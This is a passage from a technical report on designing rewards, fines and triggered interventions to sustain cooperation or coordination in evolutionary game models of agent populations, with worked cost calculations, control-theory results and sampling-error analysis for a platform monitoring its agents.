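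The best rule depended heavily on clustering. Without payments, the outcome in clustered networks depended largely on whether the hubs happened to start as cooperators or defectors. Paying all cooperators a minimal reward while they were in the minority was enough to bring the population to full cooperation, although almost the same kind of global trigger failed on the grid. A larger reward or a higher threshold only added to the cost.

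In the networks with little clustering, most agents cooperated even without payments, and many reward schemes reduced cooperation. Paying only hubs achieved little because the remaining defectors were around poorly connected agents. A global rule helped only with a threshold above about 90% and a very small or extremely large reward. The neighbourhood rule could reach full cooperation if the threshold was close to 100% and the reward was high, but it reduced cooperation over a wider range of settings than any other rule.

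### How a reward can lower cooperation

The harm comes from rewards of intermediate size. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe them as too small for cooperators to convert a group dominated by defectors, but too large for the defectors to take it over completely. The process runs as follows:

1. Without payments, the cooperators in such a group earn little and soon become defectors. The defectors then have nobody left to exploit. A defector with four cooperating partners earns 7.2, but once all four defect it earns nothing, so nobody copies it.
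2. With an intermediate reward, some of the cooperators keep cooperating. Their defecting partners do not switch, because they still earn more than the cooperators they can see.
3. The defectors go on exploiting these cooperators and keep their high earnings.
4. Agents in neighbouring, mostly cooperative groups see those earnings and copy them. Defection spreads into large groups that defectors could not otherwise have entered.
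5. There the defectors gradually run out of cooperators to exploit. Their earnings collapse, cooperation recovers, and the cycle begins again while the outside party keeps paying.

In one example, a reward of 5 with a global threshold of 80% started such a cycle in a network with little clustering. Many of these cycles would have ended in full cooperation after about 250 generations, but at a prohibitive cost. The simulations stopped after 75 generations, so some of the measured damage may come from runs that ended during a slow recovery.

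In *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023) tested random copying by running networks of 2,000 agents for 500 generations under the Fermi rule. Rewards that were too small now reduced cooperation in clustered networks as well, although Cimpeanu and colleagues had expected random copying to reduce the problem or remove it. The neighbourhood rule was the most likely to do damage, but with the right settings it was also the cheapest way to get the largest gains in cooperation in both types of network. The cheapest successful schemes still cost at least ten times less in clustered networks.

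The two studies suggest that an outside party that does not know how clustered its network is can, as a precaution, combine the neighbourhood rule with a minimum number of connections, so that the least connected cooperators receive nothing. Under deterministic copying, this almost eliminated the harmful cycles in networks with little clustering and slightly reduced costs in clustered ones. However, it also made the maximum gain somewhat smaller.

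### When a global trigger is cheaper

*Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?* (Cimpeanu, Perret and Han, 2021) gives the clearest case against neighbourhood rules. It studies fairness in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of 1 and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. The model had 10,000 agents on a regular grid. Each agent offered either 0.5 or 0.1 when proposing and insisted on at least 0.5 or 0.1 when responding, which gives four types, and a quarter of the agents started as each. Agents copied one another by the Fermi rule for 500 generations, with mutation rates from 0.0001 to 0.2.

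The next table gives the lowest total cost of reaching a required share of fair offers.

| Mutation rate | Fair offers required | Global rule | Neighbourhood rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 530 | 1,395 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 999 | 1,395 |
| 0.01 | 75% | 750 | 3,794 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 1,747 | 4,352 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 487,514 | 5,957 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 358,089 | 150,777 |

The small totals for the global rule look like one or two rounds of payment. In these cases the outside party paid fair agents, those who both offered and demanded half, as long as they made up no more than 30% of the population. About 2,500 agents qualified at the start. Paying each of them 0.3 once costs 750, and paying 0.7 once costs 1,750, almost exactly the totals in the table. After that, fair agents stayed above 30%, so the payments never resumed.

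A single intervention is enough in this game because an unfair agent earns less than the fair agents around it. An agent that offers and accepts 0.1 earns a total of 1 from four neighbours who insist on half, since they reject its offers. Each of those neighbours earns 1.75, so the unfair agent tends to copy them. In the grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector earns 7.2 and its cooperating neighbours earn 3 each, so defection spreads again as soon as the payments stop.

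The defence depends on agents who reject bad offers. If the four neighbours offer half but accept any offer, the unfair agent earns 2.8 and each neighbour earns 1.8. This helps explain why the cheapest global schemes always paid agents who were fair in both roles, rather than everyone who made fair offers.

The neighbourhood rule worked best when it paid only fair agents with at most one fair neighbour. At a reward of 0.1, the first round cost about 185 units, less than the 250 for paying all 2,500 agents. But some fair agents still qualified in later rounds, and at the lowest mutation rate the total cost was 1,395 units.

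The neighbourhood rule is cheaper when the outside party has to keep paying. At a mutation rate of 0.01, new unfair agents keep appearing, so a short period of payments does not keep fair offers at 99%. Under the cheapest global scheme, the outside party paid 0.1 to nearly all 10,000 agents in nearly all 500 generations, a total of almost half a million. Under the neighbourhood rule, it paid only the few fair agents with unfair surroundings. At a mutation rate of 0.2, no scheme reached 90% fairness, and even 75% required constant payments, which were again lower under the neighbourhood rule.

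The same reasoning fits the finding that a small global intervention was enough in clustered scale-free networks but not in the grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The network still matters. *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness* (2022) reports that hubs can make fairness cheaper to promote, particularly when the outside party accepts a lower standard of fairness.

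### Choosing which cooperative agents to pay

In the Ultimatum Game, two agents who behave equally well towards a partner can differ in how much they protect that behaviour, and the difference is greater when some agents punish or reward others. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) simulates 10,000 agents on a grid, each of them a plain cooperator, defector, punisher or rewarder. Punishers and rewarders both cooperate, but punishers also pay a cost to reduce defectors' earnings, while rewarders pay one to raise the earnings of other cooperative agents.

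The outside party could pay any combination of the three cooperative types. Paying plain cooperators alone did no better than paying nobody, and in some runs cooperation fell faster. Paying punishers, or punishers and rewarders together, produced the most cooperation. Paying plain cooperators as well did not increase cooperation in either case and sometimes lowered it.

A plain cooperator benefits when others punish defectors but bears none of the cost. Rewarding plain cooperators increases this advantage over punishers, so it can weaken the agents who limit defection. The reward was also only 1 unit, half of the 2 units an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, so a larger payment to plain cooperators might have worked. Even the best policies had little effect unless punishing and rewarding had a large impact relative to their cost, and defectors survived throughout.

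Among the fines, only fining defectors reliably helped, and fining punishers drove cooperation close to zero. But the policies that produced the most cooperation were not always best for the agents' total earnings. Punishment lowers the earnings of both parties, whereas a rewarder can give its partner more than it spends.

In coordination problems, the outside party may also have to choose which stage of an agreement to spend on. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models pairs of firms that do better by adopting different technologies. Before choosing, the firms can agree that one will take the more profitable technology and compensate the other. An outside party divides a fixed budget between rewarding firms for joining the agreement and enforcing it by rewarding compliance or punishing breaches.

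When the more profitable technology brought a benefit of 6 and the other brought 2, coordination fell steadily as more of the budget went to rewards for joining the agreement. Firms that sign the agreement and then break it also receive these rewards. When the benefits were 3 and 2, coordination stayed near its maximum until about 90% of the budget went to joining. Rewarding compliance usually worked better than punishing breaches, though punishment worked slightly better for some divisions of the budget when the benefits were 6 and 2.

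Both studies used standing incentives, so neither tested a trigger. Ogbo and colleagues also used a well-mixed population, in which agents have no fixed neighbours. The studies do show that counting cooperators can miss the relevant change. If punishers gradually turn into plain cooperators, the count stays the same but defectors can invade more easily.

### The missing cost of information

None of the cost totals for networks includes the cost of finding out who is cooperating with whom. Both scale-free studies state this omission and note that an agent's number of connections may be almost free to observe on a social network, while a neighbourhood rule requires knowing how agents behave around every candidate for payment.

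In the Ultimatum Game, with a mutation rate of 0.01 and a target of 99%, the neighbourhood rule saved about 482,000 units over 500 generations with 10,000 agents compared with the global scheme. It would remain cheaper as long as checking each agent's neighbourhood cost less than about 0.096 units per generation, nearly as much as the global scheme's reward of 0.1. At a target of 90%, the neighbourhood rule was more expensive than the global scheme even if the information was free.

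The extra expense also depends on who intervenes. Besides knowing which agents cooperated, a neighbourhood rule requires a map of who deals with whom. A platform that hosts the deals has this in its records, but a regulator may have to collect it from many firms. (Errors and delays in these observations are a separate problem.)

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*, found instead that the outside party need not monitor the population. In a Prisoner's Dilemma on a regular network, under weak selection, the lowest-cost reward schedule was constant over time. Simulations on random, small-world and scale-free networks gave the same result.

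Their result depends on how they measure cost. Let μ be the reward and m the smallest reward that makes cooperation grow. Cooperation grows in proportion to μ − m, and Wang and colleagues assume that cost rises with the square of the total payment. The cost of a given increase in cooperation is therefore proportional to μ²/(μ − m), which is lowest at μ = 2m however many agents cooperate. If cost were the amount paid, as in the other studies, the ratio would be μ/(μ − m), which keeps falling as μ rises, so no finite reward would be cheapest.

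Wang and colleagues also pay every cooperator the same amount, so they do not test whether paying only some of them would cost less. Because they assume weak selection, their simulations provide little evidence about the harmful cycles that appeared on scale-free networks when agents followed payoffs closely.

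## When can the outside party stop intervening?

The outside party can stop for good once the behaviour it wants is self-sustaining. In a game with a tipping point, the intervention only has to last until the population passes that point, which is why one or two rounds of payment were enough to secure fair offers in the Ultimatum Game. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no tipping point, so the intervention has to stay in place or be repeated.

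### A push past the tipping point

Suppose the platform's agents choose between two message formats, A and B. Two agents that both use A earn 2 each, two that both use B earn 1 each, and two that use different formats earn nothing. If a share x of the agents use A, an A-user earns 2x on average and a B-user earns 1 − x. An A-user therefore earns 3x − 1 more than a B-user, so the tipping point is x = 1/3.

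In a very large population chance averages out, and the replicator equation describes how the share changes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (average payoff of A − average payoff of B).

The factor x(1 − x) reflects how often an A-user meets a B-user, and the payoff difference sets the direction and speed of change. Under weak selection, the Fermi rule gives the same equation apart from a constant that scales the speed.

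Now suppose that only 5% use A, and the platform pays each A-user a subsidy of 1.1 per unit of time. The equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x + 0.1), so the share of A rises from any starting point. The platform spends 1.1x per head of the whole population per unit of time. If it stops at the tipping point, the total (this report's own calculation) is

cost = ∫ 1.1x dt = ∫ 1.1 / ((1 − x)(3x + 0.1)) dx, for x from 0.05 to 1/3,

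which equals (1.1/3.1) × ln 6.27, or about 0.65 per head. The push takes 4.7 units of time. If the platform left the subsidy on, nearly everyone would soon use A and the bill would be about 1.1 per head per unit of time. It would then spend as much as the whole push had cost every 0.6 units of time.

A larger subsidy makes the push cheaper:

| Subsidy per A-user | Time to reach one third | Total cost per head |
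|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 4.7 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.39 |

B starts ahead by 0.85, so a subsidy of 0.9 barely outweighs its lead, and the platform pays for a long time while little changes. However, the equation overstates the benefit of very large subsidies. Under the Fermi rule, the probability of copying cannot exceed 1, so beyond some size a larger subsidy costs more without speeding up the change.

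Stopping exactly at one third would be a mistake because the two formats earn the same there. Without the subsidy, the share of A-users stays constant in the equation, but in a real population it can drift either way by chance. With 100 agents and a selection intensity of β = 1, stopping at 34 A-users gives a 52% chance that everyone ends up using A. Stopping at 40 gives 86%, and stopping at 50 gives 99.8%. The margin has to be wider when agents copy more randomly. At β = 0.1, stopping at 50 gives only 81%, and a 98% chance requires about 72 A-users. The margin is fairly cheap. In the large-population calculation, paying until 40% use A raises the cost from 0.65 to 0.75, and paying until 50% raises it to 0.89.

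### Agents with different tipping points

The example assumes that all agents switch at the same point. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) studies what happens when agents differ in their attitude to risk. In its example, two A-users who interact earn 4 each, and two B-users earn 2 each. When an A-user meets a B-user, the A-user gets 0 and the B-user gets 3. Agents therefore do best if they all choose A, but A is the riskier choice for an individual agent. The risk-seeking 30% of the population prefer A once 2% of agents use it. The other 70% are risk-averse and prefer A only once 88% use it.

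This population can get stuck with 30% using A. Neither group wants to switch, although every agent would be better off if all used A. The average payoff is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 they would earn if all used B.

An outside party that watched only the overall share of A could easily stop too early here, because that share jumps from 2% to 30% and holds steady without payments, which looks like success. At 30%, a risk-neutral agent needs a subsidy of 1.1 to switch to A, but by the same formulas a risk-averse one needs about 1.65. A subsidy set for the average agent would not get the other 70% to switch, however long it lasted.

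Mohammadi and colleagues propose changing the agents' attitude to risk instead. They prove that this works if the planner changes a large enough share of the agents by a large enough amount. Both the share and the amount have a minimum, and exceeding one minimum doesn't make up for missing the other. A developer who trains the agents can make this change, but a platform that only sets payments hardly can.

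### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps costing money

In the platform's Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator earns about 1 unit less than a defector, however many others cooperate. If the platform pays each cooperator a reward of u, the share of cooperators x follows the replicator equation dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u − 1). If the platform brings cooperation to 95% and then stops paying, cooperation falls back to 50% after 2.9 units of time. Stopping at 99% instead only increases this to 4.6 units of time.

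The platform might hope to save money by paying in bursts. According to the replicator equation, it can't. The quantity −ln(1 − x) grows at the rate x(u − 1), and adding this up over time gives (again this report's own calculation)

total rewards per head = total cooperation + ln((1 − x at the start)/(1 − x at the end)),

where total cooperation is the share of cooperators added up over time. Whenever the population returns to an earlier state, the logarithm is zero. The platform has then paid exactly 1 unit, the size of the defectors' advantage, for each unit of cooperation. This holds for a constant reward, a fixed schedule and any trigger. The savings that Han and Tran-Thanh found under weak selection depended on chance removing the last defectors, and the replicator equation leaves chance out.

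Fines can cost less to maintain than rewards when most agents cooperate. Holding cooperation at 95% with a reward of 1 costs 0.95 per agent per unit of time. If a fine of 1 also costs 1 to impose, using it instead costs only 0.05, because few agents defect. The outside party has to keep the fine in force permanently, but it spends almost nothing on it.

### Preset plans and feedback

A platform that knew the game exactly could work out in advance when to stop. Control theorists call such a preset plan open-loop, and a policy that responds to measurements closed-loop, or feedback. In the format example, the preset plan is to pay 1.1 for 4.7 units of time. If the true starting share is 4% instead of 5%, only 18% use A when this plan ends. The population then slides back to B, and the platform has spent 0.43 per head without producing a lasting change. A feedback rule that pays until the share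 reaches one third would run for one more unit of time and cost 0.70.

An outside party that responds only to the share still has to guess how large the subsidy should be. Adaptive-gain control adjusts the size as well. In *On Adaptive-Gain Control of Replicator Dynamics in Population Games* (Zino, Ye and colleagues, 2023), the outside party adds an amount g, the gain, to one of the four payoffs and raises or lowers it in response to the population's behavior.

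For a coordination game such as the choice of format, the gain goes to A-users who meet a B-user, and it changes at the rate

dg/dt = k × g × (share of B − h).

The gain grows while the share of B is above h and shrinks while it is below h. Zino and colleagues prove that if at least a few agents use A at the start, and h is below the share of B at the tipping point (two thirds here), everyone ends up using A and the gain fades to zero. The platform can choose h without knowing the payoffs. If it is confident that A can sustain itself once half the agents use it, it can set h to one half.

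In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain has to settle at a positive constant. Zino and colleagues add the gain to the payoff for mutual cooperation and let it grow for as long as there are defectors. With payoffs of R = 1 for mutual cooperation and T = 2 for defecting against a cooperator, the gain must end above 1, since otherwise a lone defector would still do better than the cooperators around it. *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control* (Zino, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gain can keep defectors out through only one of the four payoffs. A bonus for cooperating with a defector, for instance, has no effect once the defectors are gone, so it cannot stop them from coming back.

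The gain in the rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma can only go up, which is a weakness in practice. The proof assumes that defectors die out and no new ones appear. With even a little mutation, the gain would never stop growing, and the platform would pay more and more for the same cooperation. The rule would need some way to lower the gain again, as the coordination rule does.

### What the cheapest policy looks like

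Adaptive-gain control guarantees arrival, not a low bill. Optimal control starts from a cost function and derives the policy that minimises it. Wang, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games*, apply it to a Donation Game in which the outside party rewards cooperators and fines defectors at the same time. In each interaction a cooperator receives pu and a defector pays (1 − p)u, where p between 0 and 1 sets the mix. Whatever the mix, the incentive improves the cooperators' relative position by u, so dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u − c). The cost of moving n agents from an initial share x₀ of cooperators to a target of 1 − δ is

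J = ½ ∫ [n(n − 1) × u × (px + (1 − p)(1 − x))]² dt.

The expression in square brackets is the total of all rewards and fines at a given moment. Squaring it makes one large outlay count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

Wang and colleagues use the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the standard tool for finding the lowest-cost path from each state. The incentive with the lowest total cost is u = 2c at every level of cooperation. This is twice the smallest incentive that works, the same ratio that Wang, Chen and colleagues found for rewards on networks.

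The cheapest mix of rewards and fines depends on where the population starts and where it should end. Moving from 10% to 90% cooperation costs 21% less with an equal mix than with rewards or fines alone. As cooperation rises, rewards become more expensive and fines become cheaper, so an equal mix keeps the total steady. Steady spending is cheaper here because the cost is squared. From 30% to 90%, fines alone are cheapest and cost 63% less than rewards alone. From 10% to 70%, rewards alone are cheapest.

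A constant optimum might suggest that the population state is irrelevant, but it is constant only because the defectors' advantage is. *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks* (2026) derives the solution for any Prisoner's Dilemma when the cost is ½u²:

u* = −2(kx + l(1 − x)).

Here k is a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's when the partner cooperates, and l is the same difference when the partner defects. Both are negative. The best incentive is therefore always twice the amount by which cooperators currently earn less than defectors. If T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, it rises from 2 when almost nobody cooperates to 4 when almost everybody does. A reward that applies only while cooperation is rare instead stops once cooperation becomes common.

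Mistakes by the agents can also make the state matter. In *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents misread the earnings of those they might copy. Suppose b = 2 and c = 1, cooperators see only half of what defectors earn, defectors see 90% of what cooperators earn, and the outside party uses rewards and fines equally. An incentive of 0.8 would fail without errors because it is below c. With these errors, it creates a tipping point at about 68% cooperation, above which the population moves to full cooperation. Overlooking half of defectors' earnings helps cooperation most when cooperators are plentiful, because that is when defectors earn most. Wang and colleagues show that such errors can lower the total cost, but full cooperation in this example still needs a permanent incentive of at least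 0.65.

All three of these calculations end when cooperation reaches its target. They minimize the cost of getting there but leave out the cost of keeping it there, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma never ends. They also set no deadline, which would be a problem in a coordination game. Paying twice the current shortfall would mean cutting the format subsidy from 1.7 at the start to zero at the tipping point, so the share of A would approach one third but never cross it.

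A different cost function can produce a very different policy. *Optimal control policies for evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback* (Paarporn, Eksin and colleagues, 2018) models agents who share a resource that cooperators restore and defectors degrade. The outside party can raise or lower one payoff for mutual cooperation by up to 1 unit without penalty, and wants to maximize the squared level of the resource, added up over time. Paarporn and colleagues prove that the best policy always applies either the largest increase or the largest decrease and switches abruptly between them, which engineers call bang-bang control.

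In simulations of a population that would have settled down if left alone, the best policies found made the resource swing between plenty and scarcity. The outside party discouraged cooperation near each peak and soon encouraged it again. This is probably partly because the objective squares the resource level, so a swing scores higher than a steady level with the same average. A regulator who adopted that objective would score higher but face a greater risk of running the resource down.

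### Acting only when the error is large

None of these policies penalizes intervening itself. In practice an intervention may require a meeting, a notice to all firms or a change to the payment system, so the outside party wants to act rarely. Under event-triggered control, it acts only when the error, the distance between the measured state and the target, exceeds a bound. The natural baseline for comparison is a policy that acts at fixed intervals, with the same average frequency.

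*Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 2002) showed that, for some simple systems, acting when the error reaches a bound works better than acting at fixed intervals. In the simplest of these systems, the error wanders at random, with a variance that grows by 1 per unit of time, until an action resets it to zero. If the controller acts every 4 units of time, the mean squared error is 2. If it acts whenever the error reaches 2 in either direction, it still acts every 4 units on average, but the mean squared error is only two thirds. Fixed intervals do worse because some actions come when the error is tiny, while large errors can keep growing until the next scheduled action.

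*On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2017) proves that this ratio of exactly 3 is the best possible for a single wandering quantity. When the controller resets n quantities together, the ratio is between 1 + 2/n and 3. It is smallest when all the quantities are equally noisy and equally important, and for ten such quantities it is 1.2.

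With many agents, acting at fixed intervals can work better than waiting for a trigger. *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (Meister, Aurzada and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that each monitor only their own wandering state. Whenever one reaches its bound, all agents return to a common value. Beyond a certain number of agents, fixed intervals give smaller errors for the same number of actions, even with perfect and immediate communication. This is probably because one agent reaching its bound gives almost no information about the others, and the irregular timing leaves some long gaps in which all of them drift apart. A platform that suspended every deal whenever one agent misbehaved would have a similar problem, but a trigger based on the total number of cooperators would avoid it because it measures the whole population.

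The factor of 3 doesn't carry over directly to populations whose agents copy each other. It comes from models in which the state wanders and the reset is instant, whereas cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma tends to fall and a payment takes time to raise it. If the decline is regular enough, the platform can predict when cooperation will reach a given level, and a timer works as well as a trigger. A trigger is more useful when the platform can't predict the decline.

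### Separate levels for starting and stopping

A trigger with a single threshold can keep firing indefinitely. If β = 1 and the platform pays its 2 units whenever there are 49 or fewer cooperators, the payments restart about every 17 steps of the copying process. In a continuous-time model, a badly designed trigger can fire infinitely often within a finite period, which engineers call Zeno behaviour.

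One remedy is a minimum time between actions. *On a Potential Game-theoretic Approach to Event-triggered Distributed Resource Allocation* (Bansode and Singh, 2018) derives conditions that guarantee such a minimum for agents who divide a resource by a process equivalent to the replicator equation. *Population games with replicator dynamics under event-triggered payoff provider* (Martinez-Piazuelo, Ananduta and colleagues, 2023) applies event triggering to the party that sets the payoffs, whose position is close to the platform's. Its application is electricity demand.

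Another remedy is to start at one level and stop at a different one. If the platform starts paying at 49 cooperators and stops only at 70, payments restart about every 380 steps instead of every 17.

A fixed cost per intervention makes such a gap worthwhile even where endless triggering is no danger. In the model of the wandering error, let each action cost ρ. Acting at a bound r gives a mean squared error of r²/6 and an average of 1/r² actions per unit of time, so the total cost per unit of time is

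r²/6 + ρ/r².

The average combined cost of errors and actions is lowest when the controller acts at an error bound r equal to the fourth root of 6ρ, where ρ is the cost of each action. If actions are free, the controller should correct every deviation at once. If each costs 1, it should wait until the error reaches about 1.57, and a cost 16 times higher doubles that bound. When the controller acts, the optimal policy of Thelander Andrén and colleagues brings the error all the way back to zero, not just inside the bound, because a large correction costs the same as a small one in their model. If larger corrections cost more, the best stopping point could lie somewhere between the bound and zero.

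The same logic applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the intervention has to recur anyway. The next table compares two pairs of levels under the replicator equation. The reward is 2 while payments are on, and each time payments start there is an extra cost of 0.1 per agent.

| | Start at 75%, stop at 81% | Start at 50%, stop at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation | 78% | 78% |
| Time between starts | 0.7 | 5.9 |
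| Rewards per head per unit of time | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Cost of starting per head per unit of time | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The rewards cost the same because, as shown above, the platform pays 1 unit for each unit of cooperation whatever the pattern. Widening the gap therefore saves nearly all of the starting cost. But cooperation then regularly drops to 50%, so a regulator who needs at least 75% at all times has to accept the narrower gap and its higher cost.

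In a coordination game, the platform can stop paying once the agents have settled on format A, and ideally it never has to resume. It resumes only if the share of A falls to a starting level of, say, 45%, and then pays until the share is back at 60%. Both levels should be above the tipping point. If the platform waits until the share is below one third, it has to pay for another full push against agents who are now moving towards B. The starting level should be higher if measurements are delayed or if the share can jump suddenly, as it can in populations of language-model agents. If one firm runs 30 of the 100 agents and all 30 could switch to B together, the platform would have to start paying at about 64 A-users to be sure of staying above the tipping point.

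## Can the outside party measure the state accurately and in time?

A random sample of a few hundred agents usually gives a good estimate of how many cooperate, provided the platform can tell cooperation from defection. Getting the estimate in time is harder, because agents may change faster than the outside party can respond. In the cost models, the outside party always has an exact count, so neither problem arises.

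### Estimating the share from a sample

Suppose the platform has grown to 10,000 agents and can inspect only some of them. It pays its reward whenever fewer than half of the inspected agents are honest. If 60% of all agents are honest, a random sample of 25 will have an honest minority about 15% of the time, and the platform will then pay unnecessarily. With a sample of 100 this happens about 2% of the time, and with 400 less than once in 10,000 samples.

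The size of the population hardly affects the accuracy of the estimate. If a share p of the agents cooperate, an estimate from a sample of n agents has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 10 percentage points for 25 agents and 5 for 100. Mistakes are most common near the threshold. If the threshold is half and the true share is 52%, a sample of 100 agents falls below the threshold 31% of the time. That mistake usually does little harm, since 52% is nearly as bad as 49%, unless a tipping point lies between them.

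An alarm is also less reliable when low cooperation is rare. Suppose the cooperation rate is 60% at 950 of every 1,000 checks and 40% at the other 50. With samples of 25, the platform gets about 146 false alarms and 42 correct ones. With samples of 100, it gets about 16 false alarms and 49 correct ones.

The platform can allow for this by moving the threshold. Finding x cooperators among n agents is 1.5^(n − 2x) times as likely when 40% cooperate as when 60% do. Low cooperation is 19 times rarer, so if a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, the platform should act when

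1.5^(n − 2x) > 19 × F/M.

| Cost of a miss | Sample of 25: act at | Sample of 100: act at |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 8 cooperators or fewer | 46 or fewer |
| 19 times a false alarm | 12 or fewer | 49 or fewer |
| 100 times a false alarm | 14 or fewer | 52 or fewer |

The threshold moves by about the same number of agents in both samples, so it moves by four times as many percentage points in the smaller one. A platform with poor data therefore has more reason to consider the consequences of its mistakes.

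In a coordination game, missing a decline can cost much more than reacting to a false alarm. In the earlier example of two message formats, a needless subsidy for a tenth of a unit of time costs about 0.07 per head when 60% of agents use format A. If the platform misses a decline and the population slips far back towards format B, another full push costs about 0.65. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no tipping point, so a late payment mainly means less cooperation in the meantime.

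### Errors that a larger sample does not remove

The calculation so far treats the inspected agents as independent, but agents with the same owner or the same underlying model may behave alike. If the 100 inspected agents belong to ten firms, and each firm's ten agents always do the same thing, the sample contains only ten independent observations. When 60% of firms are honest, the honest share of such a sample falls below half about 17% of the time, slightly more often than in a sample of 25 independent agents.

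The check for honesty can also be wrong. Suppose it misses 30% of the agents that hide a fault and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. If a share c of the agents is honest, the platform will measure an honest share of 0.30 + 0.65c. A trigger set at a measured 50% fires only when the true share has fallen to 31%, however many agents the platform inspects. If the platform knows the error rates, for instance from a few thorough audits, it can set the trigger at a measured 62.5%, so that it fires when the true share falls to 50%.

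Even knowing the share accurately may not be enough to choose the size of an intervention. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Ready from Day 1*, studied a planner at Amazon that charges software agents, each managing the stock of one product, for using shared delivery capacity. Two populations with similar totals can respond differently to the same charge, because some agents are much more sensitive to it than others. A forecasting model that used only totals had an error of about 13%, which rose above 20% when the mix of products changed a lot. The error of a model that also used a summary of the mix stayed at roughly 10% through moderate changes.

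Data on about 20,000 agents were enough for the planner to coordinate 500,000. That is far more than the few hundred needed to estimate a share of the population, probably because a small minority of agents respond very strongly and a small sample would contain too few of them.

### Acting on an old count

If the platform acts on an accurate but old count, it starts and stops paying too late. Under the replicator equation, a reward of 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises ln(x/(1 − x)) by 1 per unit of time, where x is the share of cooperators. Without the reward, this quantity falls at the same rate. Suppose the platform pays whenever the latest count is below 50%, but each count is one unit of time old. Cooperation will then fall to 27% before payments start and rise to 73% before they stop.

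With a delay of 2, cooperation swings between 12% and 88%. A full cycle takes four times the delay. Average cooperation stays at 50%, so average spending on the reward does not change. With a delay of 5, cooperation falls as low as 0.7%, which is less than one agent in a population of 100. There may then be no cooperators left to copy, in which case the reward has no effect until a mutation produces one.

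The platform could start paying earlier. With a delay of 1, it has to start when the count falls to 73% to keep cooperation from falling below 50%. It also knows whether it has been paying since the count was taken, so it could correct the count for that, but this requires a good model of how quickly the agents respond.

A gradual response tolerates delay better than an on-off trigger. Suppose the reward falls steadily from 2 when nobody cooperates to zero when everybody does. Cooperation then settles at 50% as long as the delay is below about 3.1 time units, whereas with the trigger, any delay makes cooperation cycle permanently.

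*Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (Quetti, Civilini and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of gradual feedback more generally, using a model in which payoffs depend on the level of cooperation some time earlier. In one example, the payoffs favour cooperation when it is rare and become a Prisoner's Dilemma as it spreads. Cooperation then settles at a steady level if the delay is below about 4.2 and oscillates permanently if the delay is longer. If the payoffs instead increasingly favour cooperation as it spreads, the population ends in full cooperation or full defection, so no such oscillation appears. The paper mentions platforms that revise their policies only after a monitoring period as a practical source of delay.

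The effect of a delay depends on how fast the agents adapt. If they begin to adapt ten times faster and the platform's committee still takes a day, a delay of 1 unit becomes a delay of 10. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members from banks, technology companies and universities discussing how AI agents could "compress decision-making latency" and so strain escalation procedures, kill switches and circuit breakers. Some members also worried about stopping the wrong thing, such as a system whose shutdown would block payments elsewhere. Others asked whether AI poses new risks compared with older algorithmic trading. These are the members' views, not the Bank's policy.

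By June, the members were distinguishing between fast and slow contagion, according to that month's Bank of England minutes. An outage at a shared provider could spread through the financial system within minutes. Correlated errors could build up slowly in many firms and become visible only when someone compares the firms. A faster response would help with the outage but not with the slow errors, which require data that no single firm has.

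*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that there may be nobody who can see the state of a whole market of AI agents, since the agents belong to many people and organisations. It adds that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so human oversight in real time will often be impossible and safeguards have to be in place beforehand. For a state-triggered intervention, this means that someone has to choose the indicator, threshold and response in advance and have software trigger the response.

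### Detecting a fall sooner

Waiting for a complete sample wastes time if the first few inspections already look bad. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method uses each observation as it arrives. Suppose the platform wants to detect a fall in cooperation from 60% to 40%, and inspects one random agent at a time. It keeps a score that rises by 1 for every defector and falls by 1 for every cooperator, but never drops below zero. When the score reaches a chosen level, the platform acts.

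A high alarm level makes false alarms rare but delays detection:

| Alarm level | Average inspections before a false alarm | Average inspections to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 | 16 |
| 10 | 800 | 40 |
| 15 | 6,500 | 65 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 90 |

If the platform instead drew a fresh sample of 100 each time and acted when fewer than half cooperated, it would get a false alarm about every 6,000 inspections and need about 100 inspections to detect the fall. CUSUM with an alarm level of 15 gives slightly fewer false alarms and detects the fall after 65 inspections.

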